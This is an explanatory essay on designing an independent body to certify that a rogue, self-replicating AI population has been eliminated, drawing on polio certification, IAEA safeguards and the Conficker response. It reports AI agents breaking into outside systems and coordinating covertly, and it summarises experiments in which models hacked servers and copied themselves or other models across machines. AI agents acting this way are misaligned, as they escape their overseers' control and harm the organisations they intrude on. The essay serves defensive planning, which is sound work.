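# Designing a credible body to declare rogue AI populations eliminated

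## Rogue AI populations and why someone would have to declare one gone

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs without the authorisation or control of any person or organisation. If it can copy itself, or restart copies stored on other machines, shutting down one copy is not enough to eliminate it. The copies together form a rogue population. By late 2026 nobody had publicly reported a rogue population that kept itself going, but researchers had shown most of the separate steps in laboratories. Several AI companies had also admitted that their agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by operating a computer) had broken into other organisations' systems.

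If a rogue population appeared, a response team from companies and government agencies would hunt down the copies. Meanwhile, the authorities might restrict networks, data centres or online services to stop the spread, which is called containment. Eventually somebody would have to judge whether any copies remained, and say so publicly, so that the restrictions could end. The certifying body makes this judgement, and its formal public statement is a declaration.

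### Weights, running copies and dormant copies

Training a model produces a file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. A running copy is one that is executing on a machine. Besides the weights, it needs software that loads them and answers requests, and usually a harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results to the model. A dormant copy is the same files stored on a machine where none of them is executing. It does no harm while dormant, but a search that looks only for activity will miss it.

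Elimination means that, within a stated scope, no copy of the AI is running without authorization and no stored copy has something attached that would restart it. It cannot require deleting every copy of the weights, because many capable models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. After an incident, many people would still lawfully have the same weights on their disks.

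A rogue population is far harder to deal with than an agent that misbehaves on its developer's own machines. The developer knows which servers the agent runs on, keeps the records and can switch the servers off. Nobody has a list of the machines a rogue population runs on. Those machines would belong to many different owners, most of them unaware of the agents, and the number of copies could grow while the response team was still counting them.

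Attacks that people run with the help of AI also fall outside the definition, however little the people do. In November 2026 Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents that found and exploited software flaws with no human involvement, probably the first attack of its kind. Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Politico's story, lists French media, entertainment and education websites as the targets. Those agents had owners, so they were not rogue. Headline writers use "rogue" more loosely. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, applied it to a malicious agent that recruits other agents to mine cryptocurrency. A self-copying program can still become rogue later, if its operator abandons it or goes to prison and nobody else can call it off.

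### What went wrong in 2026

The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 fall on the developer's side of that line. OpenAI's was the largest. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, which draws on OpenAI's report and an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, describes roughly 700 agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation in a supposedly closed environment. Between 8 and 13 July they coordinated over an unauthorised message board, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and ran code on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI detected unusual activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

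The aftermath matters more for certification than the break-in does. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected, and it expected to notify more. Some agents had altered public wiki pages, which then needed cleaning up. OpenAI had launched these agents itself, yet more than two months later it was still working out where they had been.

In May, a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies. A Meta model changed another company's internal systems, and Claude models reached the production systems of three organisations. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced these incidents to test environments that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The same outside testing firm, Irregular, was involved in all three companies' cases. Anthropic said, in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, that Claude had not copied itself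 out or deliberately tried to escape in any of its cases.

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types. Breaking in (unauthorised access to someone else's system) and breaking out (leaving a test environment) have both happened. He calls the other two, full escape and infiltration of an organisation from inside, hypothetical but perhaps nearby. A rogue population would need to escape fully and then persist.

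### Evidence that models can copy themselves

The most direct evidence on replication came in May 2026 from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single instruction to break into a named server and set up a working copy of a model and its harness there. No human stepped in afterwards. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. Open-weight models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights stay with the companies that sell them, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes.

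| Model | Weights it copied | Successes, leaving out runs where the model refused | Successes, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
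| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

The headline percentages exclude refusals, which raises some models' scores considerably. That is defensible if the question is what a model can do once it attempts the task. Scores rise steeply from one generation to the next whether or not refusals are counted.

A second experiment tested whether copies could make further copies. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next target. The sequence took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it, although the last copy could still have continued. In a more controlled version with the larger Qwen model, the success rate per step fell to 9% at the second machine and 6% at the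 third, so a chain was far from certain to continue. Air and colleagues conclude that once an agent leaves the infrastructure it started on and begins replicating, there is no single off switch.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that the test was easy in several respects. They built the target servers themselves, gave each one a simple flaw, left out the defences that a real company would have, and named the target in the prompt. In the wild, an agent would first have to find reachable, vulnerable servers with powerful enough graphics processors, and they think this search is probably the main bottleneck. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication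 hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* similarly said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably attract attention.

A model that can replicate itself may not try to. According to Air and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute had not seen a model try to replicate itself unprompted during testing, although scores for the ability to do so climbed from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Researchers have seen models try to copy their weights mainly in experiments designed to provoke such attempts. A certifying body might reasonably care less than a developer about whether models try to replicate, because it would be called in only after a system had spread, for whatever reason.

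### Cheap devices and the sceptics

Large servers are at least few in number. In a report of 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, examined whether AI could replicate without them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives the fullest account of the team's three experiments. In the first, the researchers linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, and ran a mid-sized model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across all of them at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second. They then tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could get an AI system running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types.

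The third experiment tested spread by placing an agent on one of eight emulated Android devices in Google's cloud, none of which had password protection. GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, reached all eight devices in four trials out of five and seven in the other. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* reports that it was the only model that reliably completed the cycle. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, credits "GLM-5.2 and stronger models", which seems to conflict with the other accounts. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device rather than copying itself.

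So only models too big for the devices could do the whole job reliably. Anthropic's researchers wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", in a passage that NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reproduces. They projected from past progress that models of under about 30 billion parameters could do the whole job by the end of 2026. Even then the spread would be slow. On the TV boxes, setting up one new host would take an estimated 28 to 51 hours with the smaller model and 71 to 150 with the larger. Kimwolf, a real botnet (a network of hijacked devices) made up mostly of such boxes, has about two million devices. Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting that many would take some 6,300 agent-years at the fastest of these speeds. Anthropic estimated that a botnet that big would supply only about as much computing power as 40 H100 data-centre processors.

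Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports two outside experts' views of the study. Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, thought the forecast a little early and would have said summer 2027. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms and botnets since the early 2000s, also expects self-replicating models to arrive, but he objected to the description. He said the break-in was trivial and that splitting one model across many machines is unlike a worm that puts a full copy of itself on each. He expects something closer to a dropper, a small program that gains a foothold on a device and takes its instructions from elsewhere in the network.

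If Bailey is right, a certifying body could learn little from counting infected devices about how many working copies of the model existed or where they ran, because an infected device could hold no weights. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes a related case from Anthropic's report, in which a replicator carries no model and runs on commercial AI services through stolen accounts. In that case the weights never leave the provider's servers, and most of the evidence about the population would be in the provider's records.

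### From detection to recovery

Plans for an AI loss-of-control incident usually follow the order used in ordinary cybersecurity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists the steps as detection, verification, response and recovery, and divides response into containment and neutralisation. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, and verification is confirming that it is an AI system outside human control. Containment cuts the system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or, at the extreme, electricity. Neutralisation removes the system, and recovery repairs the damage, including the damage caused by containment.

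Gruetzemacher separates accidental losses of control, where automated systems interact too fast for anyone to intervene, from adversarial ones, where an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidental losses, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading, designed to be reset quickly. A rogue population that resists removal is an adversarial case. For these cases, he wants containment to escalate in deliberate steps, each of which stays in force until verification confirms that the threat is gone.

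Containment has to stay in place until neutralisation because it only suppresses a population. A contained system may still be running somewhere, or may have left dormant copies that start again when the restrictions relax. Lifting containment before neutralisation, in Gruetzemacher's phrase, "resets the clock" to the conditions before containment began. The population might even return better prepared, since its copies could have learned from the failed attempt.

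This scheme requires verification twice, near the start to confirm that an incident is real and at the end to confirm that it is over. Gruetzemacher calls verification crucial and very challenging but places it outside the scope of his paper. His rule for ending containment therefore depends on a step that the framework does not describe. It does not specify who would confirm that the incident is over, what records they would use, or how sure they would have to be.

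### Why the declaration matters

The importance of declaring a rogue AI population eliminated depends on how much harm the restrictions do. Gruetzemacher grades containment in three classes. The lowest stays within a single facility. The middle one shuts down clusters of computers or parts of networks. The highest shuts down critical infrastructure, including power, which could harm billions of people by disrupting supplies of medicine, food and water. In the upper two classes, the harm grows each day that neutralisation continues, and a declaration of elimination would allow the restrictions to end.

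Authorities could avoid the need for a declaration by leaving some restrictions in place for good or by replacing the affected network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks replacement would give nearly complete confidence that the rogue population was gone, but he doubts that anyone would choose it unless the damage had already come close to threatening human survival. He accepts that recovery could also begin under containment, with systems returning first to a restricted "safe mode" for checks. That would reduce the disruption, but somebody would still have to decide when safe mode was no longer necessary.

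A slowly replicating population on cheap devices might never justify expensive restrictions. Anthropic's researchers advise preparing for a world in which slow replicators "are here to stay", and data on earlier botnets give this advice some support. In a study reported by NDTV, internet providers quarantined and notified customers whose devices were infected by Mirai, a botnet of the 2010s. Within 14 days, 92% of those infections were gone, against 74% without notification. That is a good result for public health on the internet, but 8% of the infections remained. If a rogue AI population could rebuild itself from a remnant, a certifying body would have to account for that 8%.

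After a real outbreak, officials would also need someone to answer rumours, because every unexplained failure would raise the suspicion that AI had caused it. In November 2026, after disruptions at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a technology contact suspected superintelligence was the cause. Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to technical faults, including a router installation and a software bug.

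Published plans have concentrated on the earlier stages. Gruetzemacher's review of the field covers emergency-preparedness work from RAND, a response playbook from Apollo Research and a threat-modelling framework from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, but mentions no body, existing or proposed, to certify that a rogue population is gone.

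## Writing the claim that will be certified

A certifying body could never prove that "no rogue AI persists", because one copy on a forgotten server would make the statement false and nobody can search every server, phone and television in the world. The statement is also too vague to check, since it doesn't specify whether a stored file of weights, a copy that a criminal runs on purpose or an unrelated rogue system would count against it. To make a claim that evidence could support, the body has to specify which model or lineage of copies it means, which state those copies must not be in, which territory or networks the claim covers, and the date on which it holds. Narrowing these terms makes the claim easier to prove but also makes it cover less.

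### How the polio commission narrowed its claim

Wild poliovirus has three types, and an independent commission of experts certifies the eradication of each one separately. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *14th Meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication* (2015) records the commission's declaration on 20 September 2015 that "indigenous wild poliovirus type 2 has been eradicated worldwide". The Initiative's *Two out of three wild poliovirus strains eradicated* (2019) announced the certification of type 3 in October 2019. Type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the Initiative's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026) gives 2029 as the earliest possible date for certifying its eradication. If the commission had insisted on certifying all three types at once, it would not yet have issued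 a worldwide certificate.

The narrow claim suited the evidence. Laboratories identify the type of virus in each sample, so the commission could check for wild type 2 specifically. None had turned up in the nearly two million samples tested since the last case, in northern India in October 1999, although the same laboratories kept finding types 1 and 3. The claim also suited a decision health authorities faced. Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus, and they wanted to drop the type 2 component in 156 countries in April 2016. The certificate was one of the conditions for doing so.

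The claim left out virus descended from the vaccine, which can circulate where too few people are immune and regain the ability to paralyse. Surveillance was still detecting such viruses in 2015, and more than 90% of them were type 2. The commission therefore asked for a clear, concise statement to go with the certificate, so that the public would not misunderstand it. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative reports that vaccine-derived type 2 virus caused 448 cases in 2024 and 161 in 2025 up to mid-November. The certificate remained true, but anyone who took it to mean that type 2 polio was gone would have been wrong.

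### Suppression, elimination and eradication

Public health also has a nearly settled vocabulary for how far a campaign has got. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* sets out five levels that experts discussed at a workshop in 1997. The levels differ in what has reached zero, over what area, and whether protective measures must continue.

| Level | Meaning for a disease | Do measures continue? | Counterpart for a rogue population |
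|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Cases down to a locally acceptable level | Yes | Suppression: some copies still run, at a level officials tolerate |
| Elimination of disease | No cases of illness in a defined area | Yes | No attacks or damage, though copies may remain |
| Elimination of infections | No infections in a defined area | Yes, to stop the agent re-establishing itself | Elimination: no running or self-restarting copy within the stated scope |
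| Eradication | No infections worldwide, permanently | No | No such copy anywhere, and no need to guard against a return |
| Extinction | The agent exists neither in nature nor in any laboratory | Not stated | No copy of the weights anywhere |

Dowdle gives smallpox as his example of eradication but no example of extinction. Eradication and extinction both look out of reach for a rogue population built on openly downloadable weights, because someone can always start the model again. A certifying body could honestly declare elimination at most, on the condition that some precautions continue.

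Suppression may often be more realistic than elimination, particularly for slow replicators on cheap devices. The body can legitimately certify suppression if it attaches a number. The Carter Center, a health charity, notes that some programmes aim to reduce a disease until it is no longer "a public health problem", and that the threshold is arbitrary. For leprosy it was fewer than one case per 10,000 people. A threshold of fewer than 200 running copies would be just as arbitrary, and riskier because the remaining copies could multiply.

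A declaration about rogue AI would have to work in dozens of languages, so it should spell out the condition ("no copy is running or set to restart itself") instead of relying on a noun such as "elimination." In June 1998, eight experts, including Dowdle, met to reconsider the definitions of disease elimination and eradication. Their *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, observed that people find the two terms hard to tell apart and that many languages treat them as synonyms. The report suggested dropping "elimination," but the term is still in use. The World Health Organization's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) uses "eradication" for wild poliovirus type 1 and "elimination" for vaccine-derived type 2.

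### Which copies belong to the population

The simplest way to identify a rogue AI is by its file's hash, a short string calculated from the file that is the same for every identical copy. Searching for a known hash is quick and produces almost no false alarms. But changing a single number in the model's weights changes the hash, and training the model a little further or compressing it to fit a smaller machine changes many of the numbers.

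Naming the model instead of the file would cover these modified versions, but it would also cover every lawful user of the same model and could still miss the rogue copies. In some of Palisade's and Anthropic's tests, agents installed a different model from their own. If GLM agents spread by installing Llama, a declaration that no rogue copy of GLM was running could be true while the Llama copies kept running. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model, a harness and a scaffold (extra software that supplies tools, memory and other services). A population could replace any of these parts and continue.

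A definition by descent avoids both problems. The population would consist of every copy that the original agent installed, directly or through other copies, whatever model the copy runs now, so modified descendants would count automatically. Polio scientists treat wild virus in much the same way. By 2024, type 1 in Afghanistan and Pakistan had diversified so much that they split two genetic clusters into eight, but they still counted all eight as type 1.

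Unlike a virus, which carries its ancestry in its genes, a rogue AI may contain no evidence of where it came from. Investigators can usually compare a further-trained model with its parent, but a Llama model that GLM installed contains no trace of GLM. They would have to establish the link from login records, shared passwords or the harness code, and sometimes those would be missing. The body therefore needs a rule for copies of unknown parentage. Counting them as members until someone explains them is demanding, and a single unexplained copy could delay a declaration for months. Ignoring them would be worse, because poorer records would then make a declaration easier to issue.

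### Running, restarting, dormant or merely stored

The easiest claim to prove is that no copy is running, because a running model uses processor time and electricity and usually exchanges traffic with other machines. The wording still has to cover replicators that hold no weights and run on stolen accounts.

A claim meant to justify lifting restrictions must cover self-restarting copies as well as running ones, since a copy that is stopped now may be set to start again next week. Investigators therefore have to examine what machines store and what they will launch on a schedule or in response to an event. On home devices, they would often need the owner's help.

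It is harder to decide whether the claim should cover dormant copies without such a trigger. Only another copy or a person can start them, so once no running or self-restarting copies are left, the remaining danger is that a person starts one. The body could reasonably leave these copies out of the claim and publish how many it found.

Weights that people store but don't run are harder for the claim to cover. If the developer published the weights, people are allowed to keep copies, so the claim has to leave stored copies out. If a thief or an agent took a company's private weights, every copy outside the company is illegitimate, but the body still should not certify that none exists, because a file on an unplugged drive produces no activity to detect.

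Polio has two parallels for this, laboratory samples and the oral vaccine. The commission handles laboratory samples of eradicated viruses under a separate scheme. In 2015 it urged countries to destroy type 2 material they did not need, and it expected fewer than 50 facilities to keep any. When type 3 was certified as eradicated, LabOnline's *Wild poliovirus type 3 eradicated worldwide* described the virus as gone "apart from specimens locked in secure containment". Nobody could list everyone who holds a copy of a popular open-weight model. The vaccine is the closer parallel, because health workers distributed it deliberately, for good reasons, and it could seed new outbreaks. The commission's remedy, in the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *GCC Statement* (2018), was to stop using the oral vaccine worldwide once wild polio was gone, but developers cannot recall weights that people have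 already downloaded.

A claim about an open-weight model can therefore cover only the population that existed up to a given date. If somebody later downloads the same model and lets it loose, that is a new incident. A body embarrassed by the return of the old population could be tempted to call it a new incident too. Publishing the rule of descent in advance limits this, because the rule assigns any copy that uses the old population's harness, accounts or machines to the old incident.

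### Copies that people run on purpose

Researchers studying the outbreak, criminals who had captured a useful tool, and perhaps intelligence services would be running some copies deliberately. A copy with a competent operator is not rogue, even if its use is illegal.

Excluding copies that are under someone's control keeps the claim provable, because otherwise a single hobbyist who kept one running could prevent a declaration indefinitely. But a government eager to finish could describe inconvenient surviving copies as controlled, and network records rarely show whether a person is in charge of a program. Two conditions would make this harder. An identifiable person must be able to stop the copy and every copy it makes, and must have demonstrated this to investigators. The declaration must also list the copies excluded on this ground.

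### Which networks, and as of when

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has had to word claims about things it may never have seen. Its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) separates findings from conclusions. For 74 countries, inspectors found "no indication" that the country had diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or had undeclared material or activities. From those findings the agency concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For another 62, the search for undeclared material was still under way, so the agency drew a conclusion only about declared material. It drew no conclusion for four countries without the required agreements in force. The European Union (2026) reports 75 and 63 countries in the first two groups for the latest round.

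"No indication" is a weak phrase on its own, because an inspector who never looks will find no indication either. The IAEA guards against this by making the wide conclusion depend on a completed evaluation and on the extra access that some countries grant. Where a country has not granted this access, the agency says it cannot give credible assurance that undeclared material is absent, even if it has found nothing suspicious. It also withholds conclusions when access stops. In January 2026 it warned Iran that without declarations and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material (IAEA, 2026).

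A certifying body could grade its networks in the same way. Cloud companies that had opened their records would get a broad conclusion. Home internet providers might get a narrower one, covering only the devices that investigators already knew about. The body would state that it had reached no conclusion about networks that refused access. This would make a declaration possible without worldwide cooperation, though a population could survive in the unexamined networks and spread back to the others. Regional polio certificates carry the same risk. In 2025 the commission noted an importation of wild poliovirus type 1 into Germany, which is in a region certified as free of it.

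A declaration should give both the date its evidence ends and the later date it is signed, because a copy of the AI could have arrived between them. A declaration can also become outdated. Before it certifies that wild poliovirus type 1 has been eradicated worldwide, the polio commission plans to require regions that already hold certificates to submit national data showing that they are still free of the virus and would have detected it if it had returned.

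### Two specimen declarations

Consider an invented incident. On 3 March an agent built on Heron, an open-weight model, leaves a company's test environment and spreads to rented cloud servers and home devices in several countries. Some copies replace Heron with a smaller model called Wren. Governments order identity checks on cloud rentals and block remote connections to home devices. The response team shuts down the last known copy on 2 June, and the certifying body reports on 1 September. A weak declaration might read:

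> After an exhaustive search, we confirm that the rogue Heron AI is eradicated. The public is safe and normal services can resume.

A strong one would be longer:

> The Heron population means every copy installed by the agent that escaped on 3 March, directly or through other copies, whatever model the copy runs. We count copies of unknown origin as members. We found no indication that any member was running, or set to restart itself, on 15 August. Annex A lists what we searched and which searches failed. We conclude that no member was running or set to restart itself on that date at the 38 cloud companies in Annex B. For the home internet providers in Annex C, we conclude only that known infected devices were clean. We draw no conclusion for the networks in Annex D, which refused access. We exclude stored Heron weights, which remain lawfully available, and four copies that named laboratories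 control. We would treat a new release from published weights as a new incident. These findings support ending identity checks on cloud rentals, but not unblocking remote connections to home devices.

In the weak declaration, "the rogue Heron AI" could mean only the Heron model, in which case surviving Wren copies would not contradict it. Paragraph 1 of the strong declaration includes those copies. "Eradicated" implies that the result is permanent and worldwide and that no further precautions are needed. Nobody could know that about a downloadable model. Paragraph 2 of the strong declaration instead uses a condition that investigators can check on particular machines, and it replaces the claim of an exhaustive search with a list that outsiders can criticise.

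The weak version has no date and no boundary, so it covers the networks that refused access as confidently as the ones investigators searched. Its promise that the public is safe goes beyond the question of whether this population was eliminated, since a different rogue population might exist. Paragraph 4 of the strong version states the awkward exclusions where critics will see them. Paragraph 5 ties each restriction to the evidence about the networks it affects. The weak version's "normal services can resume" would end the restrictions on home devices based on a search of cloud companies.

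The strong text is easier to prove wrong, because one member running at a listed cloud company on 15 August would refute it. But few people would read it. When the polio commission certified the eradication of type 2, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's press notice, *Global eradication of wild poliovirus type 2 declared* (2015), left the certificate's word "indigenous" out of its opening. Journalists would cut much more from five numbered paragraphs, so the certifying body should write the short version itself: "We found no Heron copies running at the cloud companies we searched, up to 15 August. We cannot yet say the same for home devices."

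## Choosing who has the authority to certify

A declaration like the strong one in the Heron example is worth little unless its signers can get the records, understand them and see beyond one country's networks, and have nothing to gain from the answer. No existing organisation meets all four conditions.

The certifying body needs legal power to investigate, by compelling companies to hand over records and answer questions. It does not need the response team's power to act, such as ordering a data centre to switch off a server, and having that power would make it part of the team whose work it has to judge.

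Getting either kind of power over a rogue population is hard because no single organisation governs the place where it operates. Reid and colleagues sort systems of AI agents by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may work across public infrastructure with no central authority. At each step, any one organisation has fewer of the controls within its reach. A rogue population would be in the last, open setting from its first day, and there Reid and colleagues find gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

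### Six candidates

| Candidate | Legal power | Technical skill | Reach across borders | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Over its own servers and customer accounts | Knows the model best | Wherever its own service runs, nowhere else | Very low |
| National cyber agency or AI institute | Strong at home where a statute grants it | High | Low, except through allies | Low if it also led the hunt |
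| New investigation board | Could include subpoenas | Must recruit or borrow staff | Low | High if it sits outside the agencies |
| Industry consortium | None beyond contracts and goodwill | High | Good wherever members operate | Low, since members own the networks |
| Treaty organisation | Whatever member states have accepted | Takes years to build | Widest, but only among members | Fairly high |
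| Special commission for one outbreak | Whatever its founders grant | Borrowed | As wide as its founders | Depends on who picks the members |

The developer would have the best evidence, especially about a replicator that ran on stolen accounts. But it would have the most to lose from an honest answer, and developers' recent record is poor. According to CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026), frontier AI companies largely control the investigation of their own incidents and set the scope, terms and time limits for outside groups such as METR. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company told his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox.

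*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a smaller case in which Anthropic was no faster. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company didn't notice until late September. Neither delay proves bad faith, but a company that needs two months to notice what its own model did on its own systems can't credibly vouch that nothing is happening on other people's. If the model is open-weight, the developer doesn't have the logs, so it is only one more expert.

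A national cyber agency has staff with security clearances and experience of hunting intruders. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. Yet the US government's powers over AI companies are limited. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that President Trump's order of 2 June lets developers voluntarily give agencies early access to their models but authorises no mandatory licensing. Gottheimer's bill would make reviews by the National Security Agency (NSA) compulsory before release, which would help with new models but not with copies already loose. He also questioned whether the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and advises companies, has enough people and money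 for its existing work.

Even a well-funded agency would have a conflict of interest, because it would probably have led the hunt. Officials who had spent three months shutting down copies would be judging whether they had missed any. AI institutes, the government bodies that test models, are less involved in the hunt. They could tell whether an unfamiliar model descends from a known one, but they generally have no right to see a cloud company's records.

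An investigation board would separate the people who certify elimination from those who hunt the rogue AIs. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and recommends changes without punishing anyone. Its skills in reconstructing events from damaged records, handling trade secrets and publishing findings that embarrass powerful companies carry over well. But crash investigators explain an event that is already over, whereas a certifying body has to determine whether rogue AIs are still running somewhere it hasn't looked.

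A treaty organisation such as the IAEA would have the widest reach, but it could inspect only the states that join, and only as deeply as each allows. It would also be slow to set up. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and it took effect in 1997, whereas the copies in Palisade's experiment crossed borders within hours.

A special commission could start work within weeks. The UN Security Council created one in April 1991 to oversee the removal of Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had to accept it because it had just lost a war. Nobody would have that kind of leverage over a dozen countries that were involved only because some of their residents owned infected television boxes. A commission appointed in the middle of an outbreak would also have to write its rules already knowing which verdict each rule would produce.

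### How disease certification divides the work

Public health does not pick one of these candidates. It gives the evidence, the checking and the final judgement to different people. For polio the work goes in stages:

1. The national polio programme vaccinates children, looks for cases and appoints a national certification committee. Each year the committee reports on the state of surveillance and the progress towards elimination.
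2. A regional commission evaluates the national reports. The World Health Organization (WHO) appoints its members, who are independent of the national committees and of the eradication campaign. Once the whole region meets the criteria, the commission certifies it.
3. The global commission, made up of the chairs of the six regional commissions, certifies the world.

The WHO founded the global polio commission in 1995, originally with 13 members, and asked it to write the criteria before there was anything to certify worldwide. At its first meeting, in Geneva that February, the commission adopted the test that experts had just used for the Americas: at least three years without a confirmed case of indigenous wild polio, under adequate surveillance. It issued its first global certificate twenty years later. The WHO's regional director appointed the African commission's 16 members in 1998, and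 they certified the 47-country region in August 2020, four years after the last case in Borno, Nigeria. These long gaps made it hard to suspect either commission of shaping the rules to suit the result.

None of these commissions can order a country to vaccinate anyone. Their only leverage is to withhold the certificate, which works because governments want it. The scheme has a weakness at its lowest level, where the programme chooses the committee that reviews it. The regional commission is partly meant to compensate for this.

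Since 1986, the Carter Center has led the campaign to eradicate Guinea worm disease (dracunculiasis), but it does not certify its own success. A country has to show the International Commission for the Certification of Dracunculiasis Eradication that it has gone three consecutive years without an indigenous case, and the WHO then certifies the country.

Chad reported no cases of Guinea worm from 2001 to 2009, but its surveillance was known to be poor. In 2010, preparations for certification uncovered an outbreak, and the country was still reporting cases in 2026. If the national programme had been allowed to certify itself, it could have declared the disease eliminated in good faith and been wrong.

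An AI version could use the same layers. Cloud companies and internet providers would search their own systems and report. A national panel in each country would check those reports against other evidence, and an international commission of outsiders would decide whether to certify elimination. The commission could certify providers one at a time, as the WHO does with countries for guinea worm, so that one slow company would not delay the rest. Polio certificates cover whole regions, which is slower but takes more account of spread between neighbours. Because providers' networks are all connected, the commission would need to state in each certificate that a clean provider could be reinfected from one that had not yet reported.

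The analogy with polio fails because paralysed children turn up at clinics whose staff have every reason to report them, while a cloud company that reports rogue AI copies may lose customers. A national panel therefore could not treat a company's silence the way a polio committee treats a lack of reports from a district with a good clinic.

An AI commission would also have less time than the polio committees. Those committees meet once a year because countries can keep vaccinating while they wait, a burden that everyone has already accepted. Containment does new damage every day, so an AI commission would have to complete all three stages in weeks. It could do that only if the national panels, reporting forms and criteria were in place before the outbreak.

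### The Conficker Working Group

The campaign against Conficker is the best test of an industry coalition. Conficker was a worm (a program that spreads itself from computer to computer) that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines in more than 190 countries. Infected machines checked lists of internet domain names for instructions. In January 2009 security companies, domain registrars and the Shadowserver Foundation, which fights botnets, began working out how to stop the worm's author from getting those names. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) dates the group's mailing list to 28 January. Police and academics joined, as did representatives of all eight top-level domains (endings such as .com) that the worm used. Route Fifty (2011) describes an ad hoc organisation of more than 30 companies, registrars, universities and government agencies, including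 the FBI.

One government would have struggled to do this. Domain registry operators could block a name in their own part of the internet without waiting for a treaty or a court. Controlling the names also let researchers count infections, because infected machines requesting instructions reached the researchers' servers instead, a technique called sinkholing.

The US Department of Homeland Security later paid a consultancy, the Rendon Group, to review the effort. The resulting report, *Conficker Working Group* (2011), drew on interviews with participants, but carries a disclaimer that its conclusions are not necessarily those of the department or the working group. Nearly all the participants interviewed thought the group had kept the botnet's author from using it, according to Chapman (2011), in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*. The group's biggest failure was that it could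 not eliminate the threat by cleaning the infected computers, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* adds that members wished they had focused on cleaning from the start and coordinated better with internet providers.

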